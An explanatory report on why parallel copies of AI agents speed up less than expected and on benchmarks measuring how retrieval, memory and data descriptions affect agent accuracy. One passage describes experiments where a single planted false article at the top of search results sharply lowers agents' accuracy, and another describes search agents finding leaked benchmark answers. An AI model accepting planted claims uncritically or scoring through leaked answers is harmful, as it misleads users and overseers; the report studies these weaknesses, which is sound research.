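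A filter that judges events one at a time also misses patterns made up of ordinary readings. If three neighbouring bearings are each two degrees warmer than usual, no single reading is remarkable, but together they could mean that the bearings' shared cooling system is failing.

### Independent events and events that must be combined

When the right response to an event depends on that event alone, twice as many copies of an AI system can handle twice as many events, provided they don't compete for anything else. But in the bearings example, at least one copy has to see all three readings. Earthquake warning also requires comparing readings, because a single shaking sensor may have been knocked, while many shaking together suggest a tremor.

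Any part of a job that the copies must do in sequence limits how much faster they can finish it. If s is that part's share of the original time and P is the number of copies, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/P)

The part of a job that must be done in sequence limits how much parallel copies of an agent can speed it up. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967. If the sequential part takes up 5% of the time one copy needs, 19 copies finish the job 10 times as fast, 100 copies finish it about 17 times as fast, and no number of copies can make it more than 20 times as fast. For example, an agent might spend 95 seconds reading 95 reports and 5 seconds planning and writing its answer. With 95 copies reading one report each, the job takes 6 seconds, and adding more copies wouldn't shorten it.

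The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. In the original 100 seconds, 100 copies could read 9,500 reports instead of 95. So Amdahl's law limits how far latency can fall for a job of fixed size, but throughput can still rise much higher. However, Gustafson's argument requires that the serial part doesn't grow with the job, and combining 9,500 findings would probably take longer than the 5 seconds needed to combine 95.

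*The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) treats managers as processors with limited capacity and judges an organisation by how many managers it uses and how long it takes to turn information into a decision. In each step, a processor can read one item and combine it with what it already holds. The combining operation must give the same result however the items are grouped or ordered, as adding numbers or finding the largest one does.

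The fastest arrangement of P processors, as Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, restate Radner's result, combines N items in

N/P + log₂ P steps

Each processor first works through its own N/P items. Then half of the processors pass their partial results to the other half, which add them in one step. This repeats with the remaining processors until one is left, which takes log₂ P rounds. The total of N/P + log₂ P steps is exact when P is a power of two and divides N; for other values of P that divide N, the logarithm is rounded up. *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty* (Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt, 2001) gives an example in which two managers combine ten items in six steps, five to read their shares and one to merge the results.

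For 1,000 items, the formula gives the following delays. The last column counts the items and partial results that the processors must read, a rough measure of the total work.

| Processors | Steps | Speed-up | Total reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 104 | 9.6 | 1,009 |
| 100 | 17 | 59 | 1,099 |
| 500 | 11 | 91 | 1,499 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 91 | 1,999 |

The first hundred processors save 983 steps, the next 400 save six, and another 500 save none. Even these figures are optimistic for a real system, because the model assumes, among other things, that messages take no time to send and that processors make no errors (Cukrowski, 1995, *An Economic Analysis of Numerical Data Processing in the Firm*).

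A poor arrangement of the same processors can be much slower. If one lead copy reads the reports of all the others, the delay becomes N/(P − 1) + P − 1. With 100 workers, the delay is 110 steps, because the lead has to read 100 reports one after another. This arrangement is fastest with about 32 workers, when it takes about 64 steps, and adding more makes it slower.

Schulte and Grüner also relax the assumption that processors make no errors. In their version, the processors look for the best of N options by comparing two at a time, and each comparison may be wrong. Radner's arrangement is both faster and more accurate than the two balanced hierarchies they compare it with. It is more accurate because the best option has to win fewer comparisons. If each comparison is right 90% of the time, one processor that goes through 1,024 options in sequence picks the best one in less than 1% of cases.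 With 512 processors in Radner's arrangement, the best option has to win only ten comparisons, and does so in 35% of cases. This calculation treats errors as independent, but copies of one model may make the same mistakes, and rearranging the copies won't correct them.

Science might be an example of how hard it is to combine many people's work. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter counted the advances in four published lists and reports that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter argues that the scientific community can't absorb most of what its members produce. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Such counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

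### More data or fresher data

Combining more readings gives a more precise answer, but the answer is also older by the time it is ready. Meagher and colleagues analyse this trade-off for a firm that tracks a changing quantity, say the temperature of a furnace. Each reading has a random error with variance σ²ₑ (a measure of its typical size), and the true value drifts by a random amount with variance σ²ᵥ in each step. If processors are free and unlimited, and the firm takes a new sample of n readings in every step and ignores its earlier ones, its average squared error is

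σ²ₑ/n + ⌈log₂ n⌉ σ²ᵥ

where the brackets mean rounding up. The first term falls as the sample grows. The second rises, because the furnace keeps changing while the processors combine the readings.

With σ²ₑ = 1 and σ²ᵥ = 0.01, the best sample has 64 readings. If the furnace is ten times as volatile, with σ²ᵥ = 0.1, the best sample falls to 8, and at σ²ᵥ = 1 the firm should use a single reading. So a system with access to every sensor may do better by ignoring most of them, even with unlimited processors. When processors cost money, Meagher and colleagues find that a small staff is also best in a very stable environment, because a few people can keep up with slow changes.

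Splitting up the decisions is another way to use fresher data. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) models an organisation that divides a resource among n shops whose needs keep changing. One central office takes 4 + log₂ n periods to work out the allocation, or 14 periods for 1,024 shops. If the organisation groups the shops into 32 divisions of 32, each division can allocate its own share using data only 9 periods old, but the allocation between divisions uses data 18 periods old, and the total number of operations rises by about 4%.

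In this model, the case for local decisions rests on the time it takes to combine data, not on Hayek's argument, because communication is free and nobody has tacit knowledge. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) call the effect of this delay the crowding out of recent information. They list it as a disadvantage of large organisations, whose advantages include sharing information and costs.

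### Queues and shared sources

Even independent events can delay one another if they have to use the same server. For a single server whose events arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to completion as

W = S / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average processing time and ρ is the share of time for which the server is busy. If S is 2 seconds, an event takes 4 seconds on average at 50% load, 20 seconds at 90% and 200 seconds at 99%. The delay rises so steeply because a server can't use a quiet moment to process events that haven't arrived yet, and near full load it has almost no spare time in which to clear the backlog from a busy one. If events arrived at perfectly regular intervals and all took exactly 2 seconds, no queue would form below full load.

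A large pool of copies mostly avoids this problem, since an event can go to any free copy, and with 2,200 copies one is nearly always free. But the copies may all depend on one source. Suppose each of the 1,000 events per second needs a lookup in an equipment database that handles one lookup at a time. If a lookup takes 0.9 milliseconds, the database is busy 90% of the time and each copy gets its result in 9 milliseconds on average. At 0.99 milliseconds per lookup, the average is 99 milliseconds. Above one millisecond, the database is overloaded, and adding copies of the model doesn't help. The operator can duplicate the database too, but then the duplicates disagree after each change until it has reached all of them.

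Copies can also interfere with one another when they write to the same source. Two copies might each read that the warehouse has one spare pump and assign it to different factories. To prevent this, the database can lock the record while one copy is using it, so the others have to wait. If each copy holds the lock for its full 2 seconds of processing, the system can change that record at most 30 times a minute, however many copies it has.

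Alternatively, the copies can work without a lock, and the database can reject a change if the record has changed since the copy read it. This works well when conflicts are rare. But if 100 copies all try to change the same record at once, only one succeeds in each round and the rest start again. They finish after 100 rounds, no sooner than if they had taken turns, and make 5,050 attempts to complete 100 changes.

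Parallel processing can also record events in the wrong order. Suppose a sensor reports that a valve has opened and then that it has closed. If different copies process the two reports and the "closed" report is finished first, the final record will show an open valve. The operator can avoid this by sending all events from one device to the same copy in order. If each event takes 2 seconds to process, this works for a device that sends one every 10 seconds. But if the device sends one every second, that copy falls steadily behind while thousands of others are idle. When order matters across devices and messages can take up to 5 seconds to arrive, the system also has to wait until 5 seconds after an event to rule out an earlier one that hasn't arrived yet.

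How far such conflicts slow real agents is an empirical question, which researchers have begun to study by running several agents in parallel.

### Delays that more computing cannot remove

In the sensor example, a fault that begins just after a reading goes undetected for almost 10 seconds. The average wait for the next reading is 5 seconds, and the model then takes 2, so even an infinitely fast model would only cut the average delay from 7 seconds to 5. If a technician needs an hour to reach the machine, those 2 seconds hardly matter. The company could have the sensors report every second, but running the large model without a filter would then cost ten times as much, or $432,000 a day.

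Distance also adds delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a query from London to Sydney, some 17,000 kilometres away, takes at least 170 milliseconds to return an answer. Running the model in Sydney avoids this delay for data stored there, but not for a task that repeatedly needs data from both cities.

Running experiments in parallel can save a lot of time when the results don't depend on one another. To find which of 1,000 doses is the lowest that works, a laboratory that runs one test a day needs about 10 days, because each result rules out half of the remaining doses. With 31 tests a day it needs two days, and with 999 it needs one, but it then runs about 100 times as many tests as it would at one a day. It still can't get an answer in less time than one test takes.

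The same limit applies to tests of durability. If lamps fail at random and don't age, running 1,000 lamps for one hour reveals as much about their failure rate as running one lamp for 1,000 hours. But if they wear out after 800 hours, the one-hour test won't show that. Engineers can speed up wear by running lamps hotter, but they then need earlier measurements of how failures at high temperature relate to failures in normal use.

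Other facts exist only in people's memories. An agent can ask a foreman why he always restarts one machine before the others, but if 1,000 copies of the agent each ask him a question that takes 30 seconds to answer, he will need more than eight hours to answer them all. If nobody noticed and no sensor recorded whether a valve was open on the night a pump failed, the copies can only infer the answer from whatever traces remain.

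## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change what it can find

Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to measure how much worse a system does when it can't find what it needs. Every agent gets the same 830 questions and the same collection of 100,195 web documents, and researchers can swap the retriever without changing the model.

The questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. One asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, once received help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. The clues are often on different pages. On average, 6.1 documents contain evidence for a question, and 2.9 of them contain the answer. Chen and colleagues also added about 76 distracting documents per question, which they found by having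 a model split each question into about seven simpler queries and collecting the pages that Google returned.

### How the two retrievers work

BM25, the keyword retriever, gives a document points for each query word it contains. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, the score is

score = Σₜ IDF(t) × f / (f + k₁(1 − b + b × L/L̄))

Here f is the number of times the word t appears in the document, L is the document's length and L̄ is the average length in the collection. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is higher for rarer words, so "ascetics" counts for more than "television". The fraction grows with every mention but never reaches 1. The constant k₁ sets how quickly the gain from further mentions shrinks, and b sets how much the score penalises long documents.

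The stronger retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is a language model that compares texts by their lists of numbers, called embeddings. The usual measure of closeness between the embeddings of a query q and a document d is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = q·d / (|q| |d|)

The operator computes the documents' embeddings in advance, so each search requires only one new embedding, for the query. But that embedding has to represent every clue in the question, which can blur the details.

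Neither retriever works well in a single search. When Chen and colleagues searched with the complete question, BM25's first five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents, and the embedding retriever's contained 14.5%. An agent therefore has to break the question into smaller searches and use what it learns from one to write the next.

### The same model with better access

The table gives the share of questions that each of three models answered correctly. In the third column, the agent uses the embedding retriever and can open whole documents instead of seeing only their first 512 tokens.

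| Model | Keyword search | Embedding retriever | Whole documents readable | Oracle condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 11.69% | 83.25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 43.61% | 93.49% |
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | – | – |

GPT-4.1 answered 121 of the 830 questions with keyword search and 294 with the embedding retriever. With the embedding retriever, it also made fewer searches per question (8.7 instead of 10.4) and used fewer tokens, which cut the cost of using the model from $107 to $90. These figures exclude the cost of running the retriever.

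Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents, which it did about twice per question, raised the total to 362. For 86.5% of the questions, the beginning of at least one document already contained the answer, but the agent still had to find that document and check the other clues.

In the oracle condition, GPT-4.1 answered 776 questions correctly. This means it could answer about half of the test's questions when given the documents but not when it had to find them. Human annotators reviewed the 54 questions it missed and concluded that the documents contained the answers, so those errors were failures of reasoning. The oracle score probably overstates what the model would achieve with a perfect search engine, because it received only the right documents and didn't have to recognise which were relevant or decide when to stop searching.

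Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lost even more when it had to search. It scored 25 points less than GPT-4.1 with the embedding retriever but only 10 points less when given the evidence, and part of that remaining gap arose because the evidence for 50 questions didn't fit into its context window. Much of the difference between the two models therefore came from how they searched. Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question, despite instructions to use the tool. It opened a whole document for only about one question in four, which explains why access to whole documents added just 1.3 points to its score.

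The better retriever added 7 points to Qwen3-32B's score, 21 to GPT-4.1's and 14 to GPT-5's. Qwen3-32B searched too little to benefit much. GPT-5 made more than 20 searches per question, so it could make up for some of a poor retriever's failures by searching again. It also had less room to improve. A more skilled model can therefore gain more from a better source at one level of skill and less at another.

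An agent can also find more information with the same tools by searching more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B has settings for how much it reasons before it acts. With the embedding retriever, changing the setting from low to high raised its searches per question from 1.9 to 23.9, the share of evidence documents it retrieved from 17% to 49%, and its score from 13.4% to 34.6%. More reasoning may also have improved its answers in other ways, so the extra searches don't necessarily account for the whole gain.

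### The questions that Chen and colleagues kept

These percentages apply to a selected set of questions. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. It produced no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions. For another 137, the researchers couldn't download at least one of the pages. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005. They marked the passages that supported each clue and, when something was missing, searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. They kept 830, about two-thirds of the original set.

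Some of the discarded questions were faulty. In one, the author of a book and the person who later returned to acting turned out to be two people with the same name. Others had several correct answers or depended on distances in Google Maps. But the selection also removed questions whose evidence was on pages that had disappeared, that software couldn't read, or that neither o3 nor the students could find. Systems in ordinary use face such gaps too, so GPT-4.1 would probably have scored lower on the original set, even with all the available evidence in its prompt. BrowseComp-Plus also leaves out searches across languages. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) adds them and finds that agents have more trouble both retrieving evidence and using it.

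*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined how missing documents affect an agent's training. Researchers often train search agents on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The paper found that this copy lacked 295,331 of the documents that support the answers in three popular question sets. Of the 9,000 questions in the paper's training sample, 3,321 had missing evidence.

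Zhao and colleagues trained agents with four methods, once on the original, incomplete collection and once on a completed one, and then tested them under identical conditions. The agents trained on the incomplete collection scored 2 to 6 points lower, a larger difference than that between training methods. When they left out the questions with missing evidence, the difference shrank to about one point or less. An agent that learns to search in a collection with gaps can therefore perform worse even after the gaps are filled.

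### Better settings for keyword search

In *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) argue that the original BrowseComp-Plus runs, which seemed to show that keyword search is too weak for difficult research, used poor search settings and returned too few documents. They built a search agent, Pi-Serini, that uses BM25 keyword search with three changes.

Hsu and colleagues first changed BM25's two constants to k₁ = 25 and b = 1. The usual values, k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, suit short passages, but the documents in BrowseComp-Plus average more than 5,000 words. In a document that long, a query word may appear once by accident, whereas ten mentions suggest that the document is about the subject. With the usual values, ten mentions in a document of average length add less than twice as much to its score as one mention, but with the new values they add more than seven times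 as much. Setting b to 1 also makes a word's contribution to the score depend only on its density, so ten mentions in a document of twice the average length count the same as five in one of average length.

In a trial on 100 questions with GPT-5.4, this adjustment alone raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. This is Hsu and colleagues' cleanest comparison, because the model, tools and time limit stayed the same. However, they chose the values by testing combinations on questions from the same benchmark, so a different collection may need different ones.

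The second change was depth, with each search fetching up to 1,000 documents instead of five. The third was the interface. The agent first sees extracts from the top five documents. It can then page further down the list without searching again, or open a document and read it in parts. Pi-Serini also limits the agent to five minutes per question. After three and a half minutes, the program prompts the agent to answer and blocks its tools.

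With these changes, GPT-5's accuracy using keyword search rose from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above the 73.0% it had reached with the embedding retriever in the original system. (The starting figure is 58.3% rather than 55.9% because Hsu and colleagues had a different model grade the original answers.) The cost of running all 830 questions fell from $400.4 to $94.9. GPT-5.5, a newer model, answered 83.1% correctly for $291.6.

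Better access to information probably explains only a small part of the saving. In the trial with 100 questions, adjusting BM25 reduced the cost by only about a tenth. The model's provider had already processed between 82% and 90% of the tokens and could reuse them at a lower price, and the way Pi-Serini arranges its prompts makes such reuse easier. GPT-5's 16-point gain also has several possible causes, since the retriever's settings, the depth, the reading tools, the instructions and the time limit all changed together.

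The results support the narrower claim that a capable searcher can make up for much of a retriever's weakness. If one word finds nothing, an agent can try a synonym or a name from an earlier result. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026), a study at the chip company NVIDIA, compared a weaker and a stronger embedding retriever, first in a single search and then with an agent that could search repeatedly. It scored the quality of the final list of documents from 0 to 100.

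In single searches of business documents, the stronger retriever scored 8.5 points higher than the weaker one. When gpt-oss-120B did the searching, the difference shrank to 4.0 points. On searches that require more reasoning, such as finding a theorem that helps with a mathematical problem, the difference shrank from 18.7 points to 7.4. On average, using the agent reduced the difference by 57%.

The agents only partly made up for the weaker retriever, and they were slow. The weaker retriever with an agent still scored below a single search with the stronger retriever, by 2 points on the business documents and 4 on the others. On the business documents, the agents took an average of 107 seconds per query, compared with 0.67 seconds for a single search, and read about 764,000 tokens. Researchers test separately whether another search is worth its price by making agents pay for information.

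### Evidence that an agent finds but doesn't read

Pi-Serini records which documents the search returns, which ones the agent sees extracts from, and which ones it opens or cites. With GPT-5.5, the searches returned 94.7% of the evidence documents, but the agent saw extracts from only 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. For a typical question with six evidence documents, the searches returned nearly all six, and the agent opened or cited three or four.

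Returning more documents does little to close this gap. When Hsu and colleagues let each search by GPT-5.4 return 1,000 documents instead of five, the share of evidence returned rose from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share that the agent saw never went above 74.7%. Most of the additional evidence was far down a list that the agent didn't read to the end.

Claude Haiku 4.5 retrieved almost as much of the evidence as GPT-5.5 (94.1%) but answered only 54.8% of the questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 retrieved less (81.2%) and looked at only 43.3%, yet answered 69.8% correctly. The two models differ in how well they reason and how much they remember from training, so the share of evidence a system retrieves is a poor guide to its accuracy when the models differ.

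Hsu and colleagues also examined questions on which GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7. Both agents tried candidate answers that the evidence didn't yet support. When a candidate failed, GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and return to the original clues, while Opus 4.7 often kept searching for information about the same candidate. Because the questions were chosen from those on which GPT-5.5 did better, the comparison can't show how often either agent keeps pursuing a failed candidate.

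More time helped only a little. In the trial with 100 questions, Hsu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an hour per question instead of five minutes. The share of evidence it looked at rose from 70.4% to 79.0%, but its accuracy rose only from 82% to 83%.

### Failures to retrieve and failures to use

A system can answer wrongly because it never found the evidence or because the model misused the evidence it had. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) counted these two kinds of failure separately. They gave GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about ten conversations of about 600 turns each. For each question, the model saw only five entries that a retriever supplied from a stored record, as it would for an assistant recalling what a user said months ago.

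Yuan and colleagues stored the conversations as short raw extracts, as facts that a model had picked out, or as a summary of each session. They also tried three retrieval methods. Average accuracy was 57.1% with keyword search and 73.4% with embeddings. The third method took candidates from both and had GPT-5.2 choose the best five, which raised the average to 77.2%. Raw extracts with this third method had the highest accuracy, 81.1%, although they needed the least processing to store.

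A judge model then classified wrong answers as retrieval failures if the system hadn't supplied enough information, and as utilisation failures if at least one relevant entry was present. Depending on the combination, retrieval failures affected 11% to 46% of all questions, and utilisation failures 4% to 8%. In at most another 1.4%, the answer contradicted the entries. With raw extracts, replacing keyword search with the third method reduced retrieval failures from 35.3% to 11.4%, while utilisation failures rose only from 5.1% to 6.2%.

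The label "retrieval failure" also covers details that a summary had left out, which no retriever could have recovered. This doesn't affect the figures for raw extracts, because storing them discards nothing. A question that needs two entries is harder to classify when the system finds only one, because both definitions could apply. The study used a single small model and fairly simple questions about what people had said. Utilisation failures could be more common on harder tasks.

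However, BrowseComp-Plus gives a similar figure for GPT-4.1, which failed on 6.5% of the questions when it had all the evidence. Pi-Serini adds an intermediate case, in which the search returns a document but the agent never looks at it. A retriever that ranks the document higher can help, and so can a model that reads further down the list.

Yuan and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini answer every question without any stored entries. Access to memory improved 79.0% of these answers in the best case and 46.2% in the worst. The benefit of adding memory therefore depended heavily on how the system stored and retrieved entries.

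Stored information can also show a model how to act. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object. The model completed 29.9% of the tasks without examples and 83.6% when a retriever added records of similar past episodes to the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Training the model on successful episodes produced a higher completion rate, 94.1%.

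The retrieved episodes came from a scripted expert and closely resembled the test tasks, so the gain would probably be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. Ferraz and colleagues also advise treating their comparison as qualitative, because it combines figures from different set-ups.

### Surplus and misleading text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether surplus text lowers a model's accuracy even when the model can find everything it needs. The answer affects whether an operator should give a model every document that might be relevant. The researchers put the facts of a problem at the beginning of the prompt, the question at the end and unrelated essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word, to confirm that it could still find them.

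With prompts of 30,000 tokens, the open model Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, but its accuracy in answering those 970 was 24.2% lower than with short prompts. In a simpler task, the model had to add up three numbers from a list of 50. It was right 96% of the time without essays in the prompt and less than 40% of the time with about 7,000 tokens of them.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain nothing to distract the model. The results varied widely between models and tasks. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and 1.0 on multiple-choice questions, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions. Gemini gained 6.2 points on the mathematics. In another test, they prevented the models from processing the filler, so that it only increased the distance between the facts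 and the question. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, which suggests that distance alone causes some of the loss.

Having the model copy out the relevant facts and then answer from the copy improved GPT-4o's results on a test of long prompts by up to 4%. Nearly all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better with long prompts. GPT-4.1's oracle score also shows that a model can answer accurately from a long prompt. It answered 93% of questions correctly, reading about 30,000 words per question if the evidence documents were of average length.

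Extra documents can also do harm during retrieval, by ranking above better ones. Chen and colleagues enlarged their collection from 100,195 documents to nearly 9.8 million. With the embedding retriever, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.36% to 7.11%. With BM25 keyword search, it rose from 3.49% to 5.42%, possibly because a larger collection gives a better estimate of which words are rare. Both changes involve fewer than 30 questions, but they suggest that whether a larger collection helps depends on the retriever.

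*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested how much a false article harms a model's answers. It generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and asked six OpenAI models 587 questions about them. Each model answered every question ten times under normal conditions and ten times with a false article, written to contradict the correct answer, at the top of the first search's results. All the true articles were still available, and the models could use their tools up to 100 times.

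GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% when an article making a false claim was added to what it could find. Several independent articles supported each true claim, while the false claim usually had no support elsewhere, so an agent could have noticed the conflict by comparing sources. But the agents rarely searched further and remained confident in their wrong answers. An ideal reader could have ignored the added article and done as well as before, so the whole loss came from how the agents judged what they read.

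The experiment tests a severe case. On the real web, a false article aimed at the user's exact question will rarely be the first result, unless somebody has paid for the position or manipulated the ranking. The models' training also provided no information about these invented worlds that could cast doubt on the article, as it might have for a real event.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) varies how many of ten search results are fabricated. When all ten were fabricated, agents accepted the false claim about 99% of the time. They had nothing true to compare it with, so this result is weaker evidence about their judgement than the one from Shah and Ozgur, whose agents made mistakes even though they had access to correct information.

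### Answers from memory and leaked answers

A correct answer doesn't prove that a system found the evidence. In Zhao and colleagues' training runs, 3,321 questions had evidence missing from the collection. One agent still answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once, and 831 correctly on every attempt. It may have remembered the answers from training, guessed them or found hints in other documents.

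GPT-4.1 had the same memory with both retrievers, so memory doesn't explain why it scored 14.58% with one and 35.42% with the other. Memory does complicate comparisons between models, since part of GPT-5's higher score may come from what it had already memorized. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigates whether search agents find answers by searching or only confirm what they have memorized. Its pilot study uses the document labels in BrowseComp-Plus to trace whether an agent ever encounters the correct answer. Shah and Ozgur dealt with the problem by inventing their worlds and removing any question that GPT-5 could answer without tools in at least two of four attempts.

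Developers often publish a model's scores on the same test with and without tools. The difference between the scores measures the effect of information access only if search is the only tool added.

Search can also inflate a score by finding the test's answers. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers may appear in papers, code repositories or discussion forums, and an agent that searches for a question's wording may find them. Suppose a model answers 40% of 1,000 questions correctly without tools and 60% with them, but search turns up the published answers to 100 questions. The model would have answered about 40 of those correctly without search. In the worst case, it answered the other 60 correctly only because of the leak, which would account for 6 of the 20 percentage points gained.

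Researchers can block known pages, but copies are easy to miss. A fixed collection is safer because they can check it for leaked answers before the test. The agent must then have no other route to the web, which a tool for running code could provide. The LiveBrowseComp pilot lets models run Python but bars them from using it to reach the internet.

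## Experiments with company databases and many connected tools

In BrowseComp-Plus, at least one document contains the answer to each question, so an agent can read the answer once it finds the right document. A company database rarely contains the answer to a business question, so an agent has to calculate it from many rows. Even an agent that has read every row may not know what the rows mean.

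### A query that runs but returns the wrong figure

Suppose a manager at a software company asks an agent, "What was revenue from active customers last quarter?" The company keeps its invoices in a billing database, which identifies customers by number. It keeps contracts and login records in an account database, which identifies customers by email address. A separate table links the numbers to the addresses.

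The finance department counts customers as active if their contract was in force on the last day of the quarter. The product team counts them as active if they logged in during its last 30 days. Last quarter's revenue of $10 million divides as follows:

| | Logged in recently | No recent login |
|---|---|---|
| Contract in force | $6.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Contract ended | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |

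The right answer is $8 million by the finance department's definition and $6.5 million by the product team's. Suppose the agent guesses, correctly, that the manager wants the finance department's. It writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```
SELECT SUM(invoices.amount)
FROM invoices
JOIN links ON invoices.customer_no = links.customer_no
JOIN accounts ON links.email = accounts.email
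WHERE invoices.date BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'
  AND accounts.contract_end >= '2026-09-30'
```

The two JOIN lines match each invoice to an account through the link table. But nobody has updated that table since August, so it lacks the newest customers, who paid $0.9 million. This kind of join drops any row without a match, so the query leaves out their invoices. It also double-counts $0.7 million from customers who have two email addresses, each with its own account record. The query returns $7.8 million. The database reports no error, and the two mistakes nearly cancel out, so the figure looks plausible to anyone who expected about $8 million.

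An agent can fail at this question for three reasons. The link table is stale, so the agent can't get from new customers' invoices to their account records. Nobody recorded what "active" means, so no query can reveal the definition. And the agent may add up the joined rows without checking for duplicates, which is a reasoning error because it could read the data it needed. The agent could find both the missing and the duplicated invoices by counting how many accounts each invoice matched.

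### What a description of the data adds

Researchers have measured how much such definitions help by giving the same model the same questions with and without them. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, a set of 12,751 questions about 95 databases. A model receives a question and the database's schema (its tables and columns) and writes an SQL query. The query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query written by human annotators.

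In BIRD's external-knowledge condition, the model also receives a hint about the data. One hint is that only accounts of the type "OWNER" are eligible for loans, and another is that a basketball database records the position of centre as "C". In 2023, the hints raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.88% to 54.89%, and that of a group of data engineers and database students from 72.37% to 92.96%. The people gained about as much as the model did, which suggests that the hints contained facts that SQL skill alone could not supply.

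Some of the gain may have come from hints that gave away part of the answer. *DIVER* (2026) found that many hints share exact wording with the reference query. Other hints contain facts that a system could have found by examining the database. *SEED* (2025) argues that this is true of every kind of hint except those about calculations. *Companion Agents* (2026) tested this by replacing the hints with facts that software had extracted from the database. The system RSL-SQL scored 64.67% with the original hints, 51.96% with none and 56.45% with the substitutes, so the substitutes recovered about a third of the loss. For another system, DAIL-SQL, they recovered about three-quarters.

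Newer models still benefit from the hints. Nguyen, Rezvani and Vujanic (2026), in *AptMQL-Bench*, adapted 3,186 BIRD questions to MongoDB, a database that stores nested documents instead of tables. They tested eight models, five of which appear here:

| Model | Without hints | With hints | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.92% | 37.07% | 12.15 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 44.51% | 62.46% | 17.95 |
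| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.71% | 64.72% | 17.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.01% | 67.86% | 15.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.38% | 70.34% | 12.96 |

Answers in the table count as correct even if they contain extra fields, such as a customer's whole record when the question asked only for a name. Under this rule, Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, did better with hints than Opus, the largest, did without them. Under a stricter rule that rejects extra fields, Opus without hints did better, scoring 38.45% against 34.75% for Haiku with hints. The questions, databases and scoring differ from those used in 2023, so the table can't show exactly how far models have improved since GPT-4.

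A company can describe its data with a *knowledge graph*, which represents things and the named relationships between them, such as a claim made under a policy. *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurance database. In one condition, the model saw the table definitions and wrote SQL. In the other, it saw a list of insurance concepts and their relationships and wrote a query for the graph, which software then translated into SQL. Accuracy was 16.7% with SQL and 54.2% with the graph. On questions that needed more than four tables, GPT-4 never succeeded with SQL. With the graph, it was right in 35.7% of attempts at the simpler of these questions and 38.7% at the more complex ones.

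The people who built the graph had already worked out how the tables fit together, so GPT-4 no longer had to find the right joins. The experiment doesn't show how much a written description of the data would have helped without this work. It was also small, covering 13 of the 199 tables in a standard insurance data model, and the researchers worked for data.world, the company whose platform ran the queries.

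*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) came closer to testing a written description alone, using a handwritten document of roughly 4,000 characters that explained a retailer's data. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each answered 99 questions once. Adding the document to the schema raised their accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points. The study's code is on the GitHub account of Cube, which sells semantic layers, so it would be useful for researchers with no product to sell to replicate the result.

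*GROUND* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, notes that the three models' scores were statistically indistinguishable once they had the document. The models may still differ slightly, because 99 questions are too few to detect a difference of a few points. But the result suggests that a company whose data lacks definitions could gain more from writing them down than from switching between these models.

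### Databases taken from real applications

BIRD's databases are small compared with those of a large company. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 632 tasks from applications such as Google Analytics and Salesforce, and its databases average more than 700 columns. The best system tested, an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview, completed 21.3% of the tasks.

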